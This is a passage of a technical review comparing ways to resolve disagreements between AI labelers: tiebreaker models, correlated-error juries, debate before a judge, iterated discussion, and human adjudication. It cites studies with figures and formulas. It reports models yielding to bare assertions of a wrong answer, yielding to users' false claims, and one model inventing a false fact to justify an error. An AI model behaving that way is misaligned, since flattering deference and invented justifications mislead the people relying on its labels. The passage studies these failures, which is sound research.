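| Formal, answer only | 16.4% | 31.7% | 57.7% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% | 61.0% |
| Casual remark on where the arguments diverge | 38.1% | 58.8% | 60.4% |
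| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% | 58.6% |

Depending on the wording, the models adopted the opposing answer 24% to 85% of the time, but their accuracy varied by no more than five points. The most persuasive message was the flat assertion that the answer should be C, with no reasons given. Full reasoning persuaded the models more often than partial reasoning, whether the reasoning was right or wrong.

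The quality of the reasoning had some effect on whether the model gave way. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored both arguments in 319 of the pairs on a 25-point scale. On average, the rebuttal scored 0.9 points higher than the original where the model gave way and 2.6 points lower where it held firm. Individual differences varied by about seven points in either direction, so this is only a tendency.

All of these figures are above the 50% expected from chance, unlike those for the small models in the peer experiment by Qu and colleagues. They are still far below the 100% that a perfect judge would score on these pairs.

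An original labeler acting as the judge can repeat its own mistake. When a model had first answered wrongly and then saw the right answer next to its own, it still chose its own 44% of the time. Whatever caused the error was usually still present when the model reread the question.

### A third model as tiebreaker

A third model hasn't already chosen either label. If its errors were independent of the two labelers' errors, a model that is right on 83% of all items would also be right on 83% of the disputed ones, compared with 45% for A in the running example. The real figure will be lower because disputed items tend to be harder and models tend to make the same mistakes. The main thing to find out about a tiebreaker is its accuracy on disputed items.

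In *DAFE*, Badshah and Sajjad (2025) describe the usual arrangement, which they later renamed CLEV. Two judges give a verdict on every item, and their verdict is final if they agree. If they disagree, a third model gives its own verdict and the majority wins.

With only two possible labels, calling a third model only when the first two disagree gives the same results as having all three vote on every item, because a third vote can't overturn two that match. If the first two disagree on 20% of items, the average item takes 2.2 calls instead of three. The majority label on a disputed item is always the third model's label. With three or more possible labels, all three models can differ, and the method needs another rule for choosing a label.

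In their experiment, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B judged whether answers to factual questions were correct, and GPT-3.5-turbo broke ties. Llama and Mistral disagreed on up to 20.3% of answers in an older trivia dataset and up to 44.3% in one about recent events. The researchers used kappa to measure how well the verdicts agreed with the majority view of three graduate students. The three models together had a higher kappa than any single judge in all 16 combinations of dataset and answering model. On one set of answers, Llama scored 0.833, Mistral 0.738 and GPT-3.5-turbo 0.793, while the three together scored 0.927.

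The tiebreaker, GPT-3.5-turbo, wasn't especially good. Llama agreed with the students more closely in 13 of the 16 combinations. A combination can beat all of its members by this much only if they rarely make errors on the same items, which this task probably made unusually likely. Every judge had the correct answer in its prompt, so most of the remaining errors were slips. For instance, Mistral rejected "Hermann Müller" as the German foreign minister who signed the Treaty of Versailles, although the prompt gave that name as the reference answer, and it made up a different minister to justify the rejection. Another model is unlikely to make the same slip. But when labelers have only a policy and a post to work from, a second and third model can repeat the first one's errors.

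Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) used the same arrangement on a harder labeling task in *Talked Out of the Truth*, which measured how often models that reason about images give in to a user's false claim, either in their reasoning or in their final answer. GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled each response, and Gemini 3 Flash settled the disagreement when they differed on any of three labels, which happened on 23.2% of single-turn cases and 19.8% of multi-turn ones. It decided a smaller share of the yes/no labels, between 2.3% and 8.0%.

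Gemini, the tiebreaker, differed sharply from the other two judges. It found that the reasoning showed signs of giving in for 70.1% of GPT-5.4 Mini's responses, while the other two averaged 42.5%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses it found fewer than they did, 31.1% against 46.0%. Islam and colleagues argue that this can't swing the results, because the tiebreaker votes only in disputes. That is true of the totals, which could move by at most eight points, but Gemini's vote still decides every disputed item.

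Three of the researchers also labeled 200 responses by hand, and the final labels for reasoning matched their majority view on 97.0%. This strongly supports the labels as a whole but provides almost no evidence about the tiebreaker. At the rates above, Gemini would have decided only about 12 of the 200. If all six mismatches were among those 12, the tiebreaker would have done no better than a coin toss. Measuring an adjudicator's accuracy requires a separate sample of disputed cases.

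Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, came close to providing such a sample. They reviewed 257 papers about how researchers evaluate language systems and tagged each with the concerns it raised, using a list of 22. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1 tagged the papers independently and chose identical sets of tags for 217 of them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra adjudicated the other 40. Its input was the paper, both sets of tags with the summaries behind them, and the tag definitions. It could keep either set or write a third, including tags that both labelers had missed, and it had to cite evidence from the paper.

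The researchers then checked all 257 papers by hand, including the 217 on which the labelers had agreed. This design is better than most because it can catch shared errors as well as bad adjudication. But they don't report how often they overruled GPT-6 Astra or how many of the matching tags they corrected. They kept a record of the corrections, so they could still publish both counts, which would be more informative about model adjudication than the reported 84.4% agreement rate.

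### Judges that make the same mistakes

When one tiebreaker is unreliable, the gain from adding more judges and taking a vote depends on how often the judges make the same errors. Yang, Hou and Yang give a formula for the gain.

Let *p* be a judge's average accuracy, and let *q* be its chance of being right on one particular item. On easy items *q* is close to 1, and on items that the judge consistently misreads it is close to 0. The error correlation, ρ, measures how much *q* varies. It is 0 when *q* is the same for every item, so that errors are independent, and 1 when all votes on an item are either right or wrong together. The formula assumes that *q* follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, with parameters

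α = *ps* and β = (1 − *p*)*s*, where *s* = 1/ρ − 1.

The accuracy of a jury of *K* votes is then the probability that more than half of them are right. For three votes, this is the earlier majority formula averaged over items:

accuracy = 3*m*₂ − 2*m*₃,

where *m*₂ = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*) is the average of *q*², and *m*₃ = *m*₂(*ps* + 2)/(*s* + 2) is the average of *q*³.

If a judge is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three independent calls is right 78.4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3 between the votes, accuracy drops to 73.2%. With a correlation of 0.7 it is only 70.4%, which is hardly worth the two extra calls.

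The measured correlations were at the bad end of this range. When the researchers asked the same judge repeatedly about the pairs in LLMBar, ρ was 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models. One, three and five votes from Qwen3-1.7B gave accuracies of 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2%. The formula typically predicted jury accuracy on this test to within about one point, while predictions that assumed independent errors were off by about eight. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent, so choosing judges from different companies doesn't fully solve the problem.

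*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found the same thing with judges that differ even more. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, so one might expect its mistakes to differ from those of a language model that reasons before it answers. The study compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with fast language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on 5,003 judgments that had human labels.

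The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of graded ratings and compared them with the three language models' verdicts on the same 84 items. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the models' errors had been independent of Jev's, 50.3% would have done so. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors.

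As a result, no jury was significantly more accurate than the best single judge. The researchers also simulated cascades, in which the cheap decision model answers everything first and a language model takes over where it is unsure. With those same fast models as the fallback, the best cascade beat the best single judge by only 2.7 points, even with its cutoff chosen on the test data. Cascades did save money, often more than half the cost of the best language model.

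Some of these shared "errors" may come from faults in the instructions. On one set of student essays, human raters put 36.3% of their ratings in the top two levels, while neither Jev nor any of the language models put more than 4.2% there. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria, though this doesn't explain why the Decider did much better on the essays. If Rao and Callison-Burch are right, a tenth judge using the same criteria would make the same mistake as the first nine.

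A tiebreaker has one advantage over these juries. It sees only items on which the two labelers disagree, so they can't both have made the same error. But it may still favor the labeler it resembles, and the risk is especially high if it is a newer version of that labeler. In the running example, suppose a third model picks A's label in 80% of disputes, whichever label is right. Of the 170 disputes in which one label is right, it settles 72 + 16 = 88 correctly, while always taking A's label would settle 90. A team can detect this bias by comparing how often the tiebreaker picks each labeler's label with how often that labeler turns out to be right.

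### Debate before a judge

The two sides can also attack each other's case before the judge decides, rather than just submitting finished arguments. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or another model, decides. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie, so the judge can reach the right answer even if it couldn't find that answer alone. Unlike models that discuss an item until they agree, the debaters don't have to reach agreement, and the judge takes no part in the argument.

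In the best-known early successes of debate, the judge lacked information that the debaters had. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped judges answer questions about a long passage that only the debaters could read. Debate's advantage over a single adviser shrank when the judge could read the passage too. Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues found smaller gains from debate on mathematics, coding and logic.

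When the passage is hidden from the judge, a debater who quotes the decisive sentence supplies evidence the judge doesn't have, and an opponent can supply whatever the first debater left out. Much of the benefit may come from these quotations. A judge of labels can normally read the whole post and the whole policy, so quoting them adds nothing. Debate then has to help by getting the judge to check something it would have overlooked. The early results are more relevant to labels that depend on very long documents, such as the annual reports in Gun's study.

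Elasky and colleagues tested the case where the judge sees everything. One model wrote a program or solved a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. In the debate version, a critic of the same strength also said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions.

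| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | Code | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points |

The last two changes could be due to chance. A simpler prompt halved the gain in the first row to 7.3 points. In the three successful pairings, the critic helped mostly by keeping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. Some of that gain may have come from offsetting the author's influence, since an author arguing unopposed made judges more likely to accept its solution, whether it was right or wrong.

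The pairings succeeded when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the failed pairings, the judge did less checking of its own once a critic had spoken, and treated the critic's view as evidence. Elasky and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, since they had only five pairings. If the critic is better than the judge, the simpler option is to use the critic's verdict as the label. AI supervision has a reason not to do this, because the stronger model may not be trustworthy, but that is usually not a worry when two ordinary labelers disagree. In that case, a debate should have to produce better labels than the stronger model does alone before anyone pays for it.

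Rebuttals made no measurable difference. One independent critique provided most of the benefit, at a lower cost than a full debate.

People seem to gain more from debates than models do. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges' accuracy on claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after they read a debate, and they did better than people who heard from one AI adviser. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested people and models on the same material. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known technologies, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges chose a statement before and after the debate.

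The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is not far above chance. They began below 50% partly because the researchers had made sure that about half of them held a false belief about the topic. Accuracy stayed roughly the same with a single adviser assigned to either side. Groups who voted after the debate did best, improving from 45.8% to 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence.

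The results for models were mixed:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The models already knew most of the answers, which judges of disputed labels wouldn't. Carro and colleagues also ran a version that lowered the judges' starting accuracy by instructing half of them to hold a false belief about the topic. In that version, accuracy rose from 50.3% to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 53.8% to 60.9% for GPT-4o, but barely changed for the other three proprietary models. Judges with a false belief were very hard to correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy in that group rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, but GPT-5.2's fell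 from 16.7% to 5.6%. An instructed belief isn't the same as a sincere misreading of a policy, but the result gives little reason to expect a debate to correct such a misreading.

The debaters in that experiment argued for whichever side the researchers assigned, whereas two labelers who disagree each reached their label independently. That may make their arguments more honest, and it makes a full debate less necessary. The version that takes the least compute has each labeler write one short critique of the other's label, then gives both critiques to the judge along with the policy and the post. Because critiques can mislead a judge as well as help it, the same judge should also settle a sample of the disputes without them.

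## Letting the two labelers discuss until they agree

The two labelers can reply to each other's critiques and revise their labels until they match. Papers usually call this multi-agent debate, though no outside judge picks a winner. The method copies how social scientists label interviews and transcripts. Two trained people label the same material separately, discuss their differences, and call in a third person if they can't agree.

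Early reports were favorable. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, reported that discussion among copies of a model worked better than self-correction. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) reported that ChatEval, a system in which several models discuss the quality of an answer, raised correlation with human judgments by roughly 10 to 16% over a single model.

Later results are more mixed. In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026), a single model scored 83.4% on a test about legal contracts. Groups of three to seven debaters scored between 79.8% and 80.6% and generated 2.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens. On a general knowledge test, the groups matched the single model or beat it by up to 1.8 points.

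### The procedure

A typical discussion has four steps:

1. Each labeler labels the item alone and gives its reasons.
2. If the labels differ, each labeler reads the other's label and reasons, writes a reply, and ends with a label in a fixed field.
3. They repeat this with the latest replies until the labels match or they reach a limit, often three rounds.
4. If they still disagree, the item goes to a fallback, such as a third model or a person.

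In a discussion of the post about cinema talkers, one labeler might say that throwing people in the sea is a threat. The other could answer that the policy covers only threats against a particular person. The first could then concede, or argue that "people who talk in cinemas" is specific enough. A single exchange of labels would not give the first labeler this chance to respond to an objection.

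Extra rounds produce more agreement, but they don't necessarily produce better labels. Take the earlier rule for disputes with two possible labels, which accepts a result when only one labeler switches, and repeat the exchange until that happens. If the labeler that is right switches with probability *h* in each round, and the one that is wrong with probability *b*, the share of finished discussions that end on the right label is

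*b*(1 − *h*) / [*b*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *b*)].

At the earlier rates of 30% and 60%, three rounds settle 90% of disputes, up from 54% after one, but the share of settled disputes that are settled correctly stays at 78%. If *h* and *b* are equal, the discussion is no more accurate than a coin toss and takes more compute. Real labelers won't switch at constant rates, and one that has already rejected an argument will probably reject it again.

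### Two labelers and a tutoring transcript

*Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* (Borchers, Tajik and colleagues, 2025) tested this procedure on 579 segments of online math tutoring. Labelers had to say which of eight codes, such as "Greetings" or "Guiding Feedback", applied to each segment. People had already labeled the segments with the same codebook.

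The two labelers were copies of one model, and the researchers repeated the experiment with six open models. They gave each copy a bold, empathetic or balanced personality and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. When the copies kept disagreeing, a third copy read both sides and chose the final codes. The researchers compared the result with the labels of a single copy working alone:

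| Model | Single labeler | After discussion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 89.9% | 90.0% | +0.1 |
| Phi-3 14B | 89.6% | 89.5% | −0.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 89.7% | 89.3% | −0.4 |
| OpenHermes 7B | 85.8% | 84.9% | −0.9 |
| WizardLM 2 7B | 87.2% | 85.6% | −1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 85.5% | 81.6% | −3.9 |

Discussion lowered agreement with the human labels in five of the six models, though by less than half a point in two of them. Borchers and colleagues also made 432 narrower comparisons, one for each combination of model, code, type of personality pairing and temperature. After they corrected for the number of tests, 70 differences were statistically significant. The single labeler did better in 65 of these, and discussion did better in the other five, which all involved OpenHermes and the code "Guiding Feedback".

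Personality and temperature affected how the labelers reached agreement much more than whether their final labels were correct. Higher temperatures made immediate agreement less likely in all six models, and mismatched personalities delayed agreement in four of them, but neither reliably improved the labels.

The experiment is stronger evidence against this setup than against discussion in general. The researchers read 150 conversations in which OpenHermes had corrected its use of "Guiding Feedback". Even in these successes, only about 80 of 900 turns contained a rationale, and some labelers misquoted the previous turn or discussed things the tutor never said. Better models might therefore do more with the same procedure. The codebook was also mature and clear, which left less to resolve through discussion.

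The scores are also raw agreement rates, which are a poor guide when labels are as rare as most of these codes. If the published shares hold for the whole dataset, a labeler that answered "no" to every code would match the human labels about 92% of the time, better than any model in the table. (The shares correspond to fractions of 233 segments rather than 579, so the exact figure may differ.)

### Unresolved arguments and better labels

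In Kim and Mitchell (2026), *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, the discussions were also meant to produce new labeling rules. The study used four datasets: conversations in which someone explains a topic, cases from the European Court of Human Rights, interview answers about music, and medical abstracts. For each dataset, two copies of GPT-4o-mini decided whether each of five labels was present, absent or undecidable.

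When the copies disagreed, they discussed the case for up to three rounds. If they reached agreement, they wrote a rule for similar cases. Both copies then labeled the entire dataset again, with the discussions and the new rules in the prompt.

Kappa between the two labelers was above 0.85 for every label, but F1 against the human labels averaged only 0.68 and ranged from 0.31 to 0.89. The high kappa isn't surprising, because both labelers were the same model running at temperature 0, which removes most randomness. When the labelers disagreed or either answered "undecidable", accuracy averaged 0.60.

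The main paper reports which conditions were associated with larger improvements or better final labels. Discussions helped more when the labelers had initially marked more items undecidable. The number of conflicts before discussion made no significant difference. The paper gives no average accuracy before and after the discussions, so it doesn't show how much they helped.

Surprisingly, the second pass was more accurate where the discussions had run longer and settled fewer conflicts. It was also more accurate where they had settled fewer conflicts *correctly*. Kim and Mitchell interpret this as a benefit of arguing about borderline cases. Two labelers might argue for three rounds over whether "what about negative harmony" is a question or merely raises a topic. Even if they never agree, they spell out what the code includes and excludes, and both can use the record of that argument in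 the second pass.

This is plausible, but high accuracy could instead explain the unresolved conflicts. If a model already understands a code well, the few conflicts left are likely to be the hardest ones, which a discussion will often fail to settle. The statistical analysis allows for differences between labels, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

The result also concerns accuracy over the whole dataset, not on the disputed items, so it isn't a reason to leave a particular dispute unsettled. Conflicts that persisted into the second pass were associated with smaller improvements.

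Kim and Mitchell recommend a mode that makes labelers argue harder over ambiguous items, but they didn't test one. The discussions they observed already contained a lot of repetition and very few questions, so a better first experiment might be to instruct the labelers to ask each other what a term means.

### Why discussion might change nothing on average

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect little from discussion. In its model, each labeler has an urn of colored balls, with one color for each possible label. The labeler answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back. After each round, it adds one ball in the color of each answer given in that round, including its own.

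Suppose two labelers each start with six balls for the right label and four for a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. After one round, there are three possibilities:

| First answers | Probability | Chance of answering correctly in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 36% | 8/12 |
| One right | 48% | 7/12 |
| Both wrong | 16% | 6/12 |

The average of the last column, weighted by probability, is exactly 60%. The same holds in general. If a labeler has *S* balls, of which a share *p* are for the right label, and it then hears *N* answers that are each right with probability *p*, its expected share afterwards is

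(*Sp* + *Np*) / (*S* + *N*) = *p*.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. One discussion may move toward the right label or away from it, but over many discussions the gains and losses cancel.

The result assumes that labelers respond only to how many others gave each answer, so a good argument counts no more than a bad one. It also assumes that each labeler's chance of being right equals the average among those it hears from, which is true if the labelers are identical and all hear each other.

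With two different labelers, the weaker one tends to improve and the stronger one tends to get worse. If their urns hold the same number of balls, their average accuracy stays constant. In the 1,000-item example, where A starts at 83% and B at 82%, it would stay at 82.5%, the same accuracy as settling each dispute by coin toss.

Choi and colleagues then compared discussion with a majority vote. Five copies of a model answered questions from seven tests, voting either immediately or after several rounds of discussion. Two tests were mathematical, and the other five were multiple choice, which is closer to labeling.

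| | Qwen2.5-7B, all tests | Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | Llama 3.1 8B, all tests | Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 67.2% | 62.0% | 57.4% |
| Immediate vote | 76.9% | 69.1% | 72.4% | 66.1% |
| Vote after two rounds | 73.8% | 70.3% | 69.3% | 64.7% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 68.6% | 67.6% | 62.1% |

Averaged over all tests, an immediate vote was clearly more accurate than a vote after discussion, but much of its lead came from mathematics. On simple arithmetic, Qwen's immediate vote was right 99% of the time, and its vote after two rounds of discussion only 76%. On the multiple-choice tests, two rounds of discussion raised accuracy over the immediate vote by 1.3 points for Qwen and lowered it by 1.4 for Llama. Going from two rounds to five lowered accuracy for both models.

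One multiple-choice test was a preference-labeling task, in which the models picked the more helpful or harmless of two texts. With or without discussion, accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Three GPT-4 labelers did slightly better, at 56.1% with an immediate vote and 54.6% after three rounds of discussion.

Whether discussion beats voting can depend on how a program extracts the models' answers. On grade-school math, discussion scored 75.3% and voting 67.0% with an extraction method from earlier work. When Choi and colleagues told the models to put their final answer in a standard format, discussion rose to 88.7% and voting to 94.0%. Some of the early enthusiasm for discussion may therefore come from programs misreading first-round answers.

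The theory fits the data only roughly. It predicts that the average accuracy of individual debaters stays flat, and on most tests it barely changed. But on formal logic, Qwen's average fell from 49.4% to 40.5% over five rounds, so discussion can lower accuracy in ways the theory doesn't predict.

### How one good reason could spread

A theory by Hu and colleagues (2025) allows good arguments to count for more than bad ones, as they should. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) describe the theory's assumptions alongside those of Choi and colleagues in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*.

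Hu and colleagues suppose that each response depends on a hidden concept, which in labeling could be a particular reading of the policy. A labeler treats the other responses as evidence about which reading is right. It multiplies its initial probability for each reading by how likely each response would be if that reading were correct, then rescales the results to add up to one.

Suppose a labeler gives the right reading a 40% chance, or odds of 2 to 3. It then receives an argument that is four times as likely under the right reading as under the wrong one, perhaps because the argument quotes the decisive clause. The odds become 8 to 3, or 73%. If it also receives a weaker argument for the other side, twice as likely under the wrong reading, the odds fall to 4 to 3, or 57%. The labeler now gives the right reading more than a 50% chance, even though it received one argument for each side.

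For discussion to work, at least one labeler must begin with a response that fits the right concept better than any other. Yoa and colleagues call this a correct seed. With a correct seed and some further technical conditions, discussion can in theory beat a majority vote on the first answers.

When two labelers disagree, one of them is often already right. In Peerify, one of the two labels was right in 92% of the disputes over authors' replies. But a right label with a vague reason gives the discussion little to build on, because it fits several readings about equally well.

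Hu and colleagues' more doubtful assumption is independence, meaning that once the concept is fixed, a response depends on neither the item nor the earlier discussion. The labeler can then multiply the evidence from each response as if it came from a separate source. If two labelers share a misconception, or one has copied the other, multiplying counts the same evidence twice.

The theories differ on whether labelers can tell good reasons from bad ones. Kim and Khashabi's experiments with rebuttals suggest that they can to some extent, so real labelers seem to fall somewhere between the urn model and the ideal reasoner.

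### Consensus as evidence

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) compared discussion with what they call reflection in *Who Convinced Whom?*, to separate the effect of talking from the effect of extra time to think. In both conditions, three copies of a small open model answered a question and then revised their answers over three rounds, but in the reflection condition no copy saw what the others had written. The 2,400 questions covered general knowledge and reasoning, moral judgment, and whether to refuse unsafe requests.

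| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after discussion, compared with the initial vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 points | +1.2 points |
| Unanimous wrong answers after discussion, compared with reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |
| Changed answers already fixed before the model wrote any reasoning, discussion | 65.4% | 52.4% | 48.5% |
| The same, reflection | 22.3% | 35.4% | 12.6% |

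Discussion improved accuracy by about a percentage point in two models, and Llama's half-point gain could be due to chance. In all three models, discussion also made the copies more likely to all agree on a wrong answer.

Any procedure that brings labelers together will turn some split votes into unanimous ones, both right and wrong, so the second row doesn't mean that discussion created that many new errors. But when three labelers end in agreement, the final vote no longer shows that they disagreed, even if one began with the right answer against two, and that disagreement would have been a warning that the label might be wrong. When the copies started with a two-to-one split and finished unanimous, the original majority prevailed in 73 to 83% of cases.

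For the last two rows, Batra and colleagues took responses in which a model had changed its answer, removed all the reasoning, and forced the model to answer immediately. For Qwen, the forced answer already matched its eventual answer in about two thirds of the changes made during discussion. In those cases, the model's written reasoning mostly justified a choice it had already made.

The other labeler's reasons still matter. When the researchers showed Qwen only the other copies' answers or only their reasoning, the reasoning accounted for 69% of the combined effect. Reading an argument can change a model's answer before the model writes anything, so someone who reads the transcript to find out why a labeler changed its mind may be reading an explanation it wrote afterwards.

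The researchers also extended some discussions to twelve rounds and measured how much independent evidence the final answers contained. Let *r* be the correlation between the labelers' correctness, the same kind of measure as ρ in the formula for juries of judges. The average of *k* equally correlated votes has a variance of *v*[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]/*k*, where *v* is the variance of one vote. The average of *n* independent votes has a variance of *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of effective independent voters, which for three labelers is

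*n* = 3 / (1 + 2*r*).

If the correlation *r* is 0.5, three labelers are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones. On questions where the copies had initially disagreed, three debaters were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds, which implies a correlation of 0.90 to 0.97. Three copies that reflected instead were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10. After the twelve rounds, 94 to 99% of the debating groups were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the reflecting groups.

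For two labelers, the formula becomes 2 / (1 + *r*). In the 1,000-item example, *r*, the correlation between A's and B's correctness, is about 0.41, so together they are worth about 1.4 independent labelers. If they discuss every dispute until they agree, *r* becomes 1 and together they are worth one labeler.

A low number isn't necessarily a failure, because two labelers that always persuaded each other of the right answer would also be worth only one voter. But a team shouldn't count their agreement as confirmation. It should save the labels from before the discussion, calculate kappa from those, and mark which final labels began as disputes.

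### Sharing confidence and starting from different answers

If discussion fails because labelers weigh every answer equally, it might help to indicate which answers deserve more weight. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had each model attach a confidence score from 0 to 10 to its answer. They also trained the models to give accurate scores and to use the scores they received, with a heavy penalty for high confidence in a wrong answer.

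In their version of the urn model, a labeler adds more balls for a confident answer than for a hesitant one. If labelers are more confident on average when they are right, the expected share of balls for the right label rises over time. For example, if the correct labeler reports a confidence of 8 and the incorrect one reports 6, the right label gets 8 of the 14 new balls instead of half.

The condition is hard to meet because many models report high confidence whether or not they are right. If both labelers always report a confidence of 9, sharing the scores doesn't help them settle a disagreement. A team would need to check that the correct labeler was usually the more confident one on disputed items.

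Zhu and colleagues also changed how a discussion starts. They sampled ten answers and kept five that included as many different ones as possible, so that the right answer was more likely to be among them. The combined method beat an immediate majority vote on every test:

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, vote | Qwen2.5-7B, combined method | Llama 3.1 8B, vote | Llama 3.1 8B, combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
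| Grade-school math | 90.8% | 93.2% | 87.0% | 89.0% |
| Commonsense questions | 80.8% | 82.8% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| General knowledge | 76.4% | 76.9% | 71.1% | 71.3% |
| Very hard science questions | 33.5% | 36.1% | 29.0% | 35.2% |

Training probably accounts for part of this. Models that learned to combine answers without any reward for accurate confidence did almost as well in some cases. Llama, for example, scored 35.0% on the science questions. The researchers also don't report how the trained models do when they vote without discussion, which would show whether the discussion was still necessary.

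Diversity on its own helped on most tests but lowered both models' scores on general knowledge by more than two points. Keeping the most varied answers discards information about how common each one was. If eight of ten labels are "forbidden" and the other two are "borderline" and "allowed", a varied set of five contains only three "forbidden" labels, which turns a strong majority into a narrow one. Two labelers in a dispute already have different answers, so they have less to gain from this step.

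Giving copies of one model different roles doesn't add much diversity either. When Choi and colleagues assigned roles such as doctor and psychologist for medical questions, most forms of discussion beat voting by one or two points, a difference that could be chance with only 272 questions. On grade-school math, with roles such as lawyer and economist, voting beat discussion by a wide margin.

*Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) tested one exchange of feedback between two models on questions about cultural norms. Both models were more accurate than when answering alone in 19 of 21 settings, by an average of about 7%, which is one of the better results for discussion. But both did better than they had by reviewing their own answers in only 9 settings. When a larger model made the final decision after the exchange, its answers were more accurate than those from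 self-review in 20 settings.

Batra and colleagues also tested the effect of describing who is speaking. They told a model that the other answer came from a source with a strong or a poor record on similar questions. The average effect of changing "poor" to "strong" would move a model from 50% to 64%, 71% or 87% in favor of the source's answer, depending on the model. Describing the source as a professor instead of an ordinary member of the public would move it from 50% to between 50% and 69%. Labelers therefore do respond to a stated track record, such as the sentence about past disputes in the earlier prompt.

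Yoa and colleagues skip discussion for most items. One model answers alone, and a program checks the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer. A second model challenges the first only if these probabilities show that it was unsure, and a third offers support only if the first is still unsure. They report accuracy comparable to that of full discussion, using about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single model. With two labelers, a disagreement already signals that an item needs discussion, but the probabilities could also identify items on which both gave the same answer and neither was sure.

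## Sending the disagreement to a person

Discussion, like the other methods, leaves some disputes unsettled, and these usually go to a person. People also make many mistakes, and how much a person helps depends on who they are and what they see before they decide.

In the simplest arrangement, one adjudicator reads the item and the instructions and picks a label. The adjudicator may not see the models' labels, or may see both labels with the models' names hidden, as the arbiter in Peerify did. A team can also have several people label the item separately and take a vote, or have two experts discuss it.

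*Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018) describes an expert discussion in detail. Two specialists first independently graded photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. They then took turns revising their grades, each time seeing both grades and any comments. If they still disagreed after three grades each, a senior specialist decided alone. Researchers later had pairs of models follow almost the same procedure.

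### What a person adds to the 1,000-item example

A person who is right on 85% of the 200 disputes gets 170 right, compared with 90 for always taking A's label. The 80 extra correct labels raise overall accuracy from 83.0% to 91.0%. At two minutes per dispute, the work takes 6 hours and 40 minutes, or five minutes for each extra correct label.

Having the same person relabel the 800 agreed items would probably be a mistake. The models are right on 740 of them, or 92.5%, and a person who was right on 85% would get only 680. The person might well do better on agreed items than on disputes, since agreed items tend to be easier, but the extra 27 hours of work would increase the number of correct labels only if the person's accuracy on them exceeded 92.5%.

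Adding more people after the first brings smaller gains. With two possible labels and independent errors, a majority of three people who are each right 85% of the time is right 93.9% of the time, which adds about 18 correct labels over 200 disputes. If the third person reads only the items on which the first two differ, the two extra people read about 250 items between them, or 14 for each label gained, compared with 2.5 for the first person. Real people also share some of their errors, so the true gain is likely to be smaller.

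### Votes and discussions among people

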